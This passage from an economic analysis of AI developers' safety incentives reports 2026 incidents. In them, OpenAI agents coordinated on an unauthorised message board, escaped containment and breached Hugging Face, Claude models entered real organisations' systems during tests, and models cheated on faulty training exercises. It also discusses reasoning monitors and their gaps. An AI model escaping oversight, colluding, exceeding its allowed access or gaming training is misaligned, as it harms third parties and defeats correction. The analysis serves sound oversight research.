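|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered |
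| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were misusing an internal service | The staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The service had crashed, and responders found signs that someone had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt it with some fixes, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents were active in OpenAI's own systems and had probably broken into Hugging Face | Staff stopped the test and cut research systems off from the internet, and within days shut down the model mainly responsible |

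The last two rows bear on whether companies respond to a private failure as strongly as to a public one, which the rival explanations left open. OpenAI was running security tests again within two days of the private failure of 5 July, but after the public one it kept that test switched off and paused part of its training for two weeks.

Concern for reputation would explain the difference, but so would two other facts. On 5 July the responders knew of damage only to OpenAI's own systems, whereas by 20 July another company was a victim. The leaders who dealt with the July outage also didn't understand what a different team had seen in May. Someone who thinks they are repairing a damaged server will restart it sooner than someone who knows that a group of agents has been cooperating to escape.

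The timing is inconclusive too. OpenAI took its most drastic steps on 20 July, a day before the public learned of its role. But Hugging Face had already announced the incident, so OpenAI could expect to be identified.

Technical difficulty explains little of the failure to notice the escape. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged suspicious behaviour. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI later replayed the July records through an expanded version of this software, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay somewhat overstates how well the software would have done in July, because OpenAI now knew what to look for, but the basic method already existed then.

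OpenAI has given two accounts of why it wasn't watching. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it had concentrated its monitoring on models used internally and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. In the technical report eight days later, it said it had concentrated on internal coding rather than research work. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth. Both suggest that managers misjudged where the danger was, though cost may have mattered too. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

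An independent review did not cover the warnings of May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis, and that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings that the company had missed or failed to act on, but it drew on OpenAI's own report. A company has little reason to invent such admissions, so they are probably true, though they may be incomplete.

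### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the test environments. Each test's instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

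Nobody at Anthropic raised the alarm during the incidents. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that the company began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. In August, while collecting records for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found an older, fourth incident from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then ran an automated search of roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

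Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they thought their targets were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It now thinks it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The first account of an incident may therefore understate the problem even when it is honest.

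Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the three incidents, because nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. He was pressing Anthropic for more information and had no reason to be generous, but he was right at the time. Anthropic has since published the record of the most worrying incident. Its agreement with METR lets the reviewers see records from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information with them, so METR can ask about the earlier months in a way that the reviewers at OpenAI could not.

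### Visible tests with hidden containment

Both failures happened during tests of dangerous abilities, which make up much of a system card. Readers of the card see the score but not the network settings meant to keep the model away from everyone else's computers, and those settings failed at both companies. This can be read as a small example of the multitask problem, with effort going into the test and not into the containment around it.

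Outsiders also couldn't see the quality of the test. OpenAI's security test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever answered correctly before the incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. When agents couldn't find a legitimate solution, they kept looking for another way. A published score would be the same whether the unsolved tasks were very hard or impossible, so outsiders would give a company no credit for spending weeks checking which they were. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each task has a solution before running it.

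But OpenAI's containment was weak in places where the work earns no credit from anyone. The first escapes, in May, happened during training runs, which outsiders don't score and OpenAI doesn't publish. If the company had been moving effort from hidden work to visible work, we would expect the effect to be more visible in the testing environment than in the training environment. Both had the same weakness, so it seems more likely that OpenAI had underestimated its models everywhere.

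### Did exposure increase hidden work?

The reputational model's second prediction was that after a public failure, hidden work would jump and visible work would fall modestly, and that these changes would then fade somewhat as people stopped asking.

OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, and let each kind of work resume only after checking it. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. The company says the new security requirements have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and built software to block models from leaving their test environments.

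Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security and related work doesn't belong on this list, because the incidents can't have caused it. The transfer became widely known after the incidents, when the company described it in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But the effort began in early April, and most teams had finished by early summer. Anthropic didn't discover the incidents until late July.

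Visible work did not obviously fall. Anthropic paused some tests because the tests themselves had become dangerous, but it has since resumed them. Both companies also published far more about their safety work than usual. This is consistent with the model. In the earlier example, making security fully visible cut reports from 17 units to 12.7 because the company's stake in its reputation stayed the same. A scandal probably raises that stake as well, and if the stake rose to more than about 2.6 times its old level, reports and security would both increase. But because the model allows visible work to either rise or fall, its prediction is harder to refute than it first seemed.

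The increase seems to have lasted at least four months. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal use of them that involves tools. There is a little evidence that the monitoring works. In September a model in training reached the internet through another configuration mistake. Business Today reports, using OpenAI's own figures, that the company's system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. New incidents have kept people asking questions, so it is too early to tell whether the increase will fade once they stop.

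### Reputation, new information or better models

Factors other than concern for reputation could also have caused the jump. Managers had just learned that their models could do things they hadn't expected, and the models improved in the same few weeks. OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its next model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

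The dates partly separate these causes. OpenAI restricted its research systems in July, before it announced its finding about Astra, so the incident better explains those steps. On 7 August, the company introduced a further rule requiring monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. This rule applies to Astra because of what Astra can do, and a public scandal about a different model wouldn't by itself have led to it. The two-week pause falls in between, and OpenAI's explanations of it mention both causes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back a larger training run until 28 August, when its new requirements were in place.

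Anthropic's search of its own records helps to show whether it was protecting its reputation or responding to new information. Anthropic had no known failure to answer for when OpenAI disclosed the breach, yet it started looking within two days. A company that cared only about its image might have preferred not to look, because it would have to disclose or conceal whatever it found. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic's managers had learned of a danger they hadn't considered and wanted to know whether they had it too, although the company may have worried that one of the affected organisations would find out first.

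A more general argument about warning signs appeared online in September 2026. On this view, companies spend on safety only as much as commercial incentives justify, and those incentives depend on how dangerous AI seems to companies, governments and the public. If spending falls behind what more capable models require, visible failures become more likely. Those failures make people more aware of the risk, and spending catches up.

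By this argument, charities that fund safety research mostly save companies money if they pay for work the companies would soon have done anyway. If the work prevents small failures, it also prevents the alarm that would have made companies spend more on safety. The argument doesn't apply to research that has little effect on warning signs, such as work on how countries could verify a treaty. It also stops applying once models are capable enough to take over, because the first sign of inadequate safety might then be a failure nobody recovers from.

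The summer's events fit this account well, though it includes no figures on what companies spend. It concerns the total amount of safety work rather than the mix, but it has an implication for the mix because companies can respond only to failures they know about. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. If someone copied a developer's model weights without leaving a trace, nothing would prompt a correction. Companies would then correct the neglect that leads to noticeable failures and leave the rest, which is roughly the multitask claim about hidden work.

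### Hidden work before anyone was asking

If companies did hidden work only in response to attention, they should have done little of it before the incidents. In 2025, Anthropic had already described more than 100 controls for protecting its model weights, and its account of the spring of 2026 describes much more than that.

In early April the security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, because it thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. Researchers who had been training new models joined product engineers in working on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped work on most new features. No team could return to its old work until it had met strict criteria. Among other things, the company reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters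 to block unapproved outgoing traffic.

The people came from product development and research. Anthropic doesn't mention taking anyone from writing system cards or running evaluations, so the effort neither corrected nor created an imbalance between visible and hidden safety work. It mainly shows that a company can greatly increase hidden security work without a scandal to prompt it. Anthropic most likely acted because it had just built an AI model valuable enough for well-funded attackers to want to steal, a motive the multitask model already allows for.

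In April, Anthropic also stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month, which is harder to explain by self-interest. It had discovered that some of its training had accidentally rewarded or penalised what models wrote in their private reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real thinking, which would make monitoring useless. Staff were also creating training exercises faster than they could check them, and models were learning to cheat on the faulty ones. Anthropic rebuilt its review process and found problems in over 10% of the exercises it was using.

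The company had a commercial reason to fix the faulty exercises, because models that cheat are worse products. But few customers would ever notice that a model's reasoning had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. A month's freeze over a problem that only insiders knew about is fairly strong evidence that the company sometimes acts on hidden risks even when no one is watching.

The strength of this evidence depends on how far one trusts Anthropic, which told the story in a post defending its record a month after it had disclosed the break-ins. If Anthropic had privately found other problems and ignored them, it would be unlikely to mention them there. It does admit some failings. For example, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty exercises as false alarms. It also concedes that the whole effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners,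 which is where the break-ins happened.

A lapse that came to light in August suggests the opposite. Since May 2025 Anthropic has publicly relied on filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the filters did not cover conversations between the models and Anthropic's contractors. For eleven months, outsiders could see that the filters existed but not that they had this large gap. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, and nobody has reported that a contractor misused a model.

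The public learned of the lapse from Anthropic's own risk report, but most journalists led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment. So a company can disclose a serious failure of hidden work and attract relatively little attention, which weakens both the reputational reward for fixing such failures and the penalty for admitting them.

### Older testimony: the compute pledge and the interview studies

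People who have worked inside AI companies can sometimes describe what outsiders can't see, including how managers weighed one kind of safety work against another. The older accounts describe much smaller companies with weaker models, so they are better evidence of how the companies worked then than of how they work now.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to working out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team set up for this work, resigned in May 2024. According to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), he said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Press reports from the month he resigned, citing unnamed people who knew the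 team's work, said the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That summer he said it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, which was a different promise from the original. Suppose a company with 100 units of computing power promises 20 of them to one team, then grows to 1,000 units. It can keep that promise with 2% of its computing power. A promise like Altman's later one would take at least 200 units, but the company could count evaluations, content filters and anything else it classed as safety.

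The pledge shows how a company can earn credit for a public promise even when outsiders cannot see whether it is kept. Anyone could read the announcement, but outsiders could not see how many chips the team got until its members left. Leike complained that products came before safety, and nobody in these accounts claims that the missing computing power went to more publishable safety work. The episode is therefore better evidence of racing, and of too little safety work overall, than of a shift from hidden to visible safety work.

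Two interview studies of staff who worked on responsible AI, such as checking products for unfair treatment of some users, come closer to the original economic model. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said that their companies acted mainly under outside pressure, such as bad press, and that performance measures left out responsible AI work, so people did it on top of their official jobs. Ali, Christin and colleagues heard similar complaints in about two dozen interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Interviewees said that companies prioritized product launches and rewarded what they could measure, and that ethics work was hard to measure.

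These employees were in much the same position as Holmström and Milgrom's worker. Their accounts also support the idea that exposure prompts hidden work. But both samples are small and consist of people who had chosen this work and agreed to talk about it. People whose jobs went smoothly may have had less to say. The measured task was also usually shipping products, so the interviews describe product work displacing safety work more than one kind of safety work displacing another.

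### A safety writer's resignation in 2026

A more recent account comes from David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major models and resigned in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes from Robinson's essay explaining his resignation. Robinson had overseen the reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's current safety framework, but as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

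David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, said in a radio interview that OpenAI had grown by trying things out and learning from the results (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He thought this had worked for chatbots, but said agents that act in the world need layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Infobae reports that he also criticized the company for training and releasing dangerous models while it kept publishing warnings about them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company keeps strengthening its safety practices and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

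Robinson, who was in charge of the visible documents, thought the safety practices behind them were inadequate. This is what we would expect if reputation were pulling effort toward documents, but he doesn't say that writing the reports took people away from security or alignment. He blames the company's habits and speed. He says the problem with alignment is that nobody knows how to do it, not that it lacks resources or effort. If he is right, moving staff from system cards to alignment research would achieve less than the multitask claim suggests.

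Robinson's testimony has limits. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his job as explaining the models to the public on behalf of the teams that built them, and notes that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. He would have known a great deal about what went into a safety report, but less about how well engineers had secured the weights. People who resign in protest are also a self-selected group, even though there were many in 2026. Joshua Achiam's agreement therefore carries some weight, because he still worked at OpenAI when he publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism correct. He attributed the problem to models outgrowing practices that had been good enough a year earlier, which is again an explanation based on capability rather than reputation.

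None of these witnesses describes a manager choosing between a publishable evaluation and a security control, but internal records might. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's allegations that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet examined these claims. If the case gets far enough for the state to demand staffing plans and budgets, those documents could show how OpenAI divided its safety work before July, when few outsiders were asking about it.

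## Remedies that follow from the model

California's lawsuit may reveal OpenAI's staffing plans. If they show that credit for evaluation reports drew engineers away from security, the theory suggests several remedies. Each depends on conditions that may not hold at an AI developer, and some would do harm if the problem were instead too little safety work of every kind.

### Weaken the reward for visible work

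The simplest remedy is to reward reports less. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding any task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. They think their theory could help explain why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage. Agarwal and colleagues' study of ESG bonuses suggests that company boards already act on this idea.

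No board sets the reward that an AI developer gets for its reports, and if a single audience ignored the reports, that reward would fall only a little.

Separate principals don't always reward an agent too strongly, though. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models two regulators who can monitor a firm's conduct and set targets for its costs. If the regulators don't fully coordinate, they monitor the firm more and set easier targets than they would together. But the public can't monitor an AI developer's conduct, so it has to rely mostly on published results.

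An influential rater acting alone could still help by capping the credit it gives for reports. In the worked example with γ = 0.5, a reward of 6 for every unit of reports led to 18 units of reports and 6 of security. If the reward stopped after 13 units, the company would do 13 units of reports and 8.5 of security. Wan and colleagues' impression that large companies mainly want to avoid a very low ranking suggests that some credit already levels off in a similar way.

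Managers can also keep the reward from reaching their staff, for example by not basing promotions on published papers. That helps if engineers choose what to work on. But the company still gains as much from each paper, so its executives have just as much reason to assign people to write papers.

### Give the tasks to different people

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. Under some simplifying assumptions, they found that each task should be one person's responsibility. The tasks that are easiest to measure should go to one worker and the rest to the other, even if the two are equally good at everything. The employer can then offer the first worker a strong reward, because she has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect.

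Suppose a manager has two engineers who find reports and security work equally tiring per hour. Each willingly does 20 units of work, and their combined work is worth 16√(reports × security), so neither task has any value without the other. If both engineers do both tasks, the manager has to pay fixed wages, because any reward for reports would make them drop security. Together they do 20 units of each task, worth 320.

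If one engineer does only reports and the other only security, the manager can offer the first a reward of 6 per unit. She then does 26 units of reports, while her colleague still does 20 of security. The surplus is about 347 after subtracting 18 for her extra effort.

A developer can follow this advice by having separate evaluation and security teams. But an executive still divides people and chips between the teams, and so still has to choose between the two kinds of work. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) makes this point about any manager who divides one pool of resources among several activities. If credit for reports makes the evaluation team more valuable to the company, the executive will give it the next hire, however strictly the two teams keep to their own work.

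A protected budget for the hidden task would help if outsiders could verify it. OpenAI tried to create one by promising computing power for alignment research, but outsiders couldn't see whether the company was keeping its promise.

Outside evaluators with their own funding separate the jobs more completely. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, so its salaries don't come out of the same budget as the security team's. Some competition for resources remains, because developers give METR access and free use of their models, and their staff spend time answering questions.

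### Restrict the competing work

An employer who can't reward a hidden task can make it more attractive by limiting what else the agent may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect employers to restrict personal business at work most severely when the job is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can safely have more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because commissions give the salesperson a reason to sell.

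Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Anderson and Schmittlein's finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff when part of a sales representative's performance was hard to measure. An independent representative could spend the time selling other companies' products, but an employer can forbid its own staff to do that. The pattern also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's separate theory of who should own assets, so it isn't a clean test of the multitask model.

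A limit is attractive because the principal only has to observe the visible task. In the worked example, with a fixed reward of 6 and γ = 0.5, capping reports at 10 units would restore security from 6 units to 10 and raise the surplus from 120 to 160. If the tasks were independent, the same cap would lower the surplus from 166 to 160, because it would prevent useful reports without protecting security.

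In a real company, engineers barred from writing more evaluation reports could end up building products instead of securing the weights. A limit on product work may therefore protect hidden safety work better than a limit on evaluations. Anthropic limited product work in this way in the spring of 2026, when it froze most new product features. Even this limit required some internal measurement, because someone had to judge when each team had done enough security work to resume building features.

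Limits on product work would also help if racing were the main cause of the neglect, provided that they applied to competitors too.

### Appoint leaders who care more about the hidden task

Chaigneau and colleagues propose choosing a leader whose preferences differ from the board's. In their model a manager puts a share a of the company's resources into profits and the rest into "impact", which stands for any worthwhile activity that is harder to measure. The true output of each activity, V, and its measured performance, P, are

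V₁ = a·v₁ and P₁ = a·p₁ for profits

V₂ = (1 − a)·v₂ and P₂ = (1 − a)·p₂ for impact

Only the manager knows v and p, which vary with circumstances. A measure is good if its p moves closely with its v. The manager also has a preferred way to divide the resources and dislikes departing from it.

Tying pay to a measure makes the manager act on what they know, but also leads them to exploit the measure's errors. The board therefore does best to reward profits strongly and impact weakly, although this leads the manager to put too many resources into profits. Weakening the reward for profits would make the manager use less of their knowledge, while strengthening the reward for impact would lead them to improve the measure more than the impact itself. The board can avoid both problems by hiring a manager who leans towards impact.

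In a simplified version, an AI developer has 100 engineers, the company measures profits perfectly, and nobody measures hidden safety work. The board wants 60 engineers on products when the year is good for products and 40 when it is bad, but only the chief executive can tell which kind of year it is. Tying the chief executive's pay strongly to profits makes them assign 30 more engineers to products than they would personally prefer in a good year, and 10 more in a bad one.

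| Chief executive's own preferred number on products | Pay for profits | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, like the board's average | None | 50 | 50 |
| 50, like the board's average | Strong | 80 | 60 |
| 30 | Strong | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | Strong | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | Twice as strong | 70 | 30 |

The chief executive who prefers 30 makes the decisions the board wants. One who prefers 10 leaves products short of staff. Doubling the pay corrects the average number of engineers, but the number then swings too far from year to year. Chaigneau and colleagues likewise find that a manager's bias adds value up to a point and then reduces it, and that the bias is worth less when departing from the usual division of resources is costly for the manager or the company.

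Their model implies that paying executives mainly for financial results doesn't show whether a company is sincere about its social mission, though critics often call the combination greenwashing. A company that cared only about profits would pay this way, but so would a board that had hired someone devoted to the mission, because it would need strong profit incentives to stop that person from taking the mission too far.

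Work by Bénabou and Tirole, which Chaigneau and colleagues discuss, reaches a different conclusion about motivated people. In it, people who care more about the unmeasured task choose weaker profit incentives, if their choice differs at all, because strong ones would draw them away from that task. An AI developer's board would therefore have to know whether a safety-minded leader needs commercial pressure or protection from it.

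In the table, a leader's preference changes the company's starting point but not how far a given reward moves it, which fits Lu's finding about nonprofit nursing homes.

Boards can't easily tell what a candidate really cares about. Chaigneau and colleagues consider managers who show their preferences through past decisions, donations and volunteering, and find that under some conditions they exaggerate these preferences. An AI developer would also need a leader who cares about hidden work in particular, because someone who mainly wanted the company to look safe would favour reports even more than outsiders do. A leader's bias may also have nothing to do with safety. The paper's examples include Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whom people see as putting ambitious technology ahead of financial returns.

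### Inspect the hidden work when the visible work looks good

Sinclair-Desgagné's *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (1999) recommends auditing the hidden task only after the agent has done well on the visible one. The agent then can't profit from good visible work without having done the hidden work too. Under this rule, an inspector with limited time would visit companies whose reports look strong, rather than the weak-looking ones the inspector might be inclined to visit.

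Suppose a developer has ten engineers. Each one who works on reports adds 10 percentage points to the chance that outsiders judge the developer's report strong. Each one who works on security adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the developer would pass an inspection. If a strong report earns credit worth 100 and nobody inspects, all ten engineers will work on reports.

Now suppose a strong report brings inspectors, and the company gets the 100 only if it passes the inspection. With five engineers on each task, its expected credit is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25, the highest of any split. With seven on reports and three on security, it is 21. One more person on security adds 5 to the expected credit when five people work on reports and 8 when eight do, so better reports give the company more reason to work on security.

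Inspecting after weak reports would have the opposite effect, leading the company to give up one of the two tasks. Suppose the company earns 100 if its report is strong, with no inspection, or if its report is weak but it passes an inspection. It would earn 75 on average with five engineers on each task, but 100 with all ten on either one.

The example shows only why the tasks come to support each other. Sinclair-Desgagné finds that such audits are the best possible scheme under two assumptions. The first is, roughly, that results on one task carry no information about effort on the other. The second is that the agent's prudence, meaning how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than three times their risk aversion. No one has tested the scheme on AI developers.

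This remedy suits an agent with many principals better than a weaker reward does. In *Incentives in Common Agency*, several principals disagree about what the agent should do. If risk aversion falls fast enough as the agent gets richer, the principals would coordinate on rewards that make the tasks complements. Sinclair-Desgagné's *Principles versus principal* applies the idea to the chief executive of a polluting company, who answers to shareholders and to an outside group that cares about the environment.

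At an AI developer, an impressive system card could prompt an inspection of weight security. Inspectors would need the right to inspect and the skill to judge what they found, and their timing would have to be unpredictable, since effort at nursing homes faded after inspections. Harsh penalties could also discourage companies from publishing. If failing an inspection carried a penalty of 100 on top of the lost credit, the company would do best to assign only two or three engineers to reports, partly because inspectors would then come less often.

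### When a new measure helps

Outsiders could also routinely measure hidden work, so that it earns credit as reports do. The benefit depends on what remains hidden. Suppose the developer has a third task, long-term alignment research, and every pair of tasks competes as strongly as reports and security did when γ was 0.5. The developer does 10 units of each task if it gets no credit for any.

| Credit per unit | Reports | Security | Alignment research |
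|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for reports | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 for reports and 6 for security | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 for reports and 3 for security | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 6 for one task, which evaluators pick at random afterwards | 11 | 11 | 11 |

If security work starts to earn credit and reports keep the credit they already earn, the company does much more security work, but alignment research, which outsiders still cannot see, falls from 7 units to 4. If a unit of reports is worth 4 and a unit of security 12, as before, the change leaves the company and the public jointly better off unless a unit of alignment research is worth more than 29.

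If outsiders divide the same total credit between reports and security, security nearly doubles and alignment research doesn't decline any further. Some of this shift in credit should happen without planning, because people who can judge a company's security rely less on its reports to decide how careful it is.

The last row has the most even result. The company can't tell which task will count, so it expects 2 per unit from each and has no reason to neglect any. This only works if evaluators can look at everything.

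An unreliable measure can be worse than none. In Zhu's (2019) theoretical model, adding information that is imprecise but responds strongly to effort can make a well-functioning arrangement collapse, so that the agent stops trying. This happens because the principal can't commit to not being too tough. If evaluators could find something alarming at even a careful developer, and customers punished every such finding, being careful would do little for the developer's reputation.

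### The embedded evaluators of 2026

Promises made in September 2026 could let outsiders see much more of the work now hidden from them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, leaders of the main US developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

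This kind of access lets outsiders see work that a system card leaves out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

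Anthropic and OpenAI have done this differently. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's four assessors on 16 November. The table shows the arrangements as of the start of December.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
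| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks in general; six people have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
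| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | OpenAI must approve the staff it talks to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good the internal alignment evaluations are; six weeks from early December | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

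Anthropic was also working with Accenture, a consulting company, though that partnership was at an early stage.

None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers how well the company protects its model weights. They will make alignment tests and monitoring easier for outsiders to judge, but weight security will stay about as hidden as before. This is closest to the second row of the earlier table, where credit for one more task left the remaining hidden task worse off. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to the last row, because staff with wide access can investigate whatever worries them, so the company can't be sure what they will examine.

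Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of partners. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce also states, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

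Evaluators' findings affect a company's reputation only if they can tell people about them. In November, METR published a separate review of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). After about 11 weeks with internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers of the risk report could hardly have worked out for themselves.

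Yet they couldn't check it either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the cuts. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

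If the public trusts the evaluator, a conclusion without the evidence may be enough to give a company credit or blame, so it matters a lot who the evaluator is. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Both developers also choose their own evaluators, which could allow a bias like the one researchers found with ESG bonuses, where boards favoured measures on which the company already did well.

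Some findings could improve hidden work without reaching the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A committee able and willing to question executives might do more for hidden work than a large audience that reads a shortened report.

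Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. Under Apollo's terms, if someone OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. The team also has no access to OpenAI's internal messaging. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators who hear only from approved staff are less likely to learn about neglected work that the company hasn't thought to show them or doesn't want them to see.
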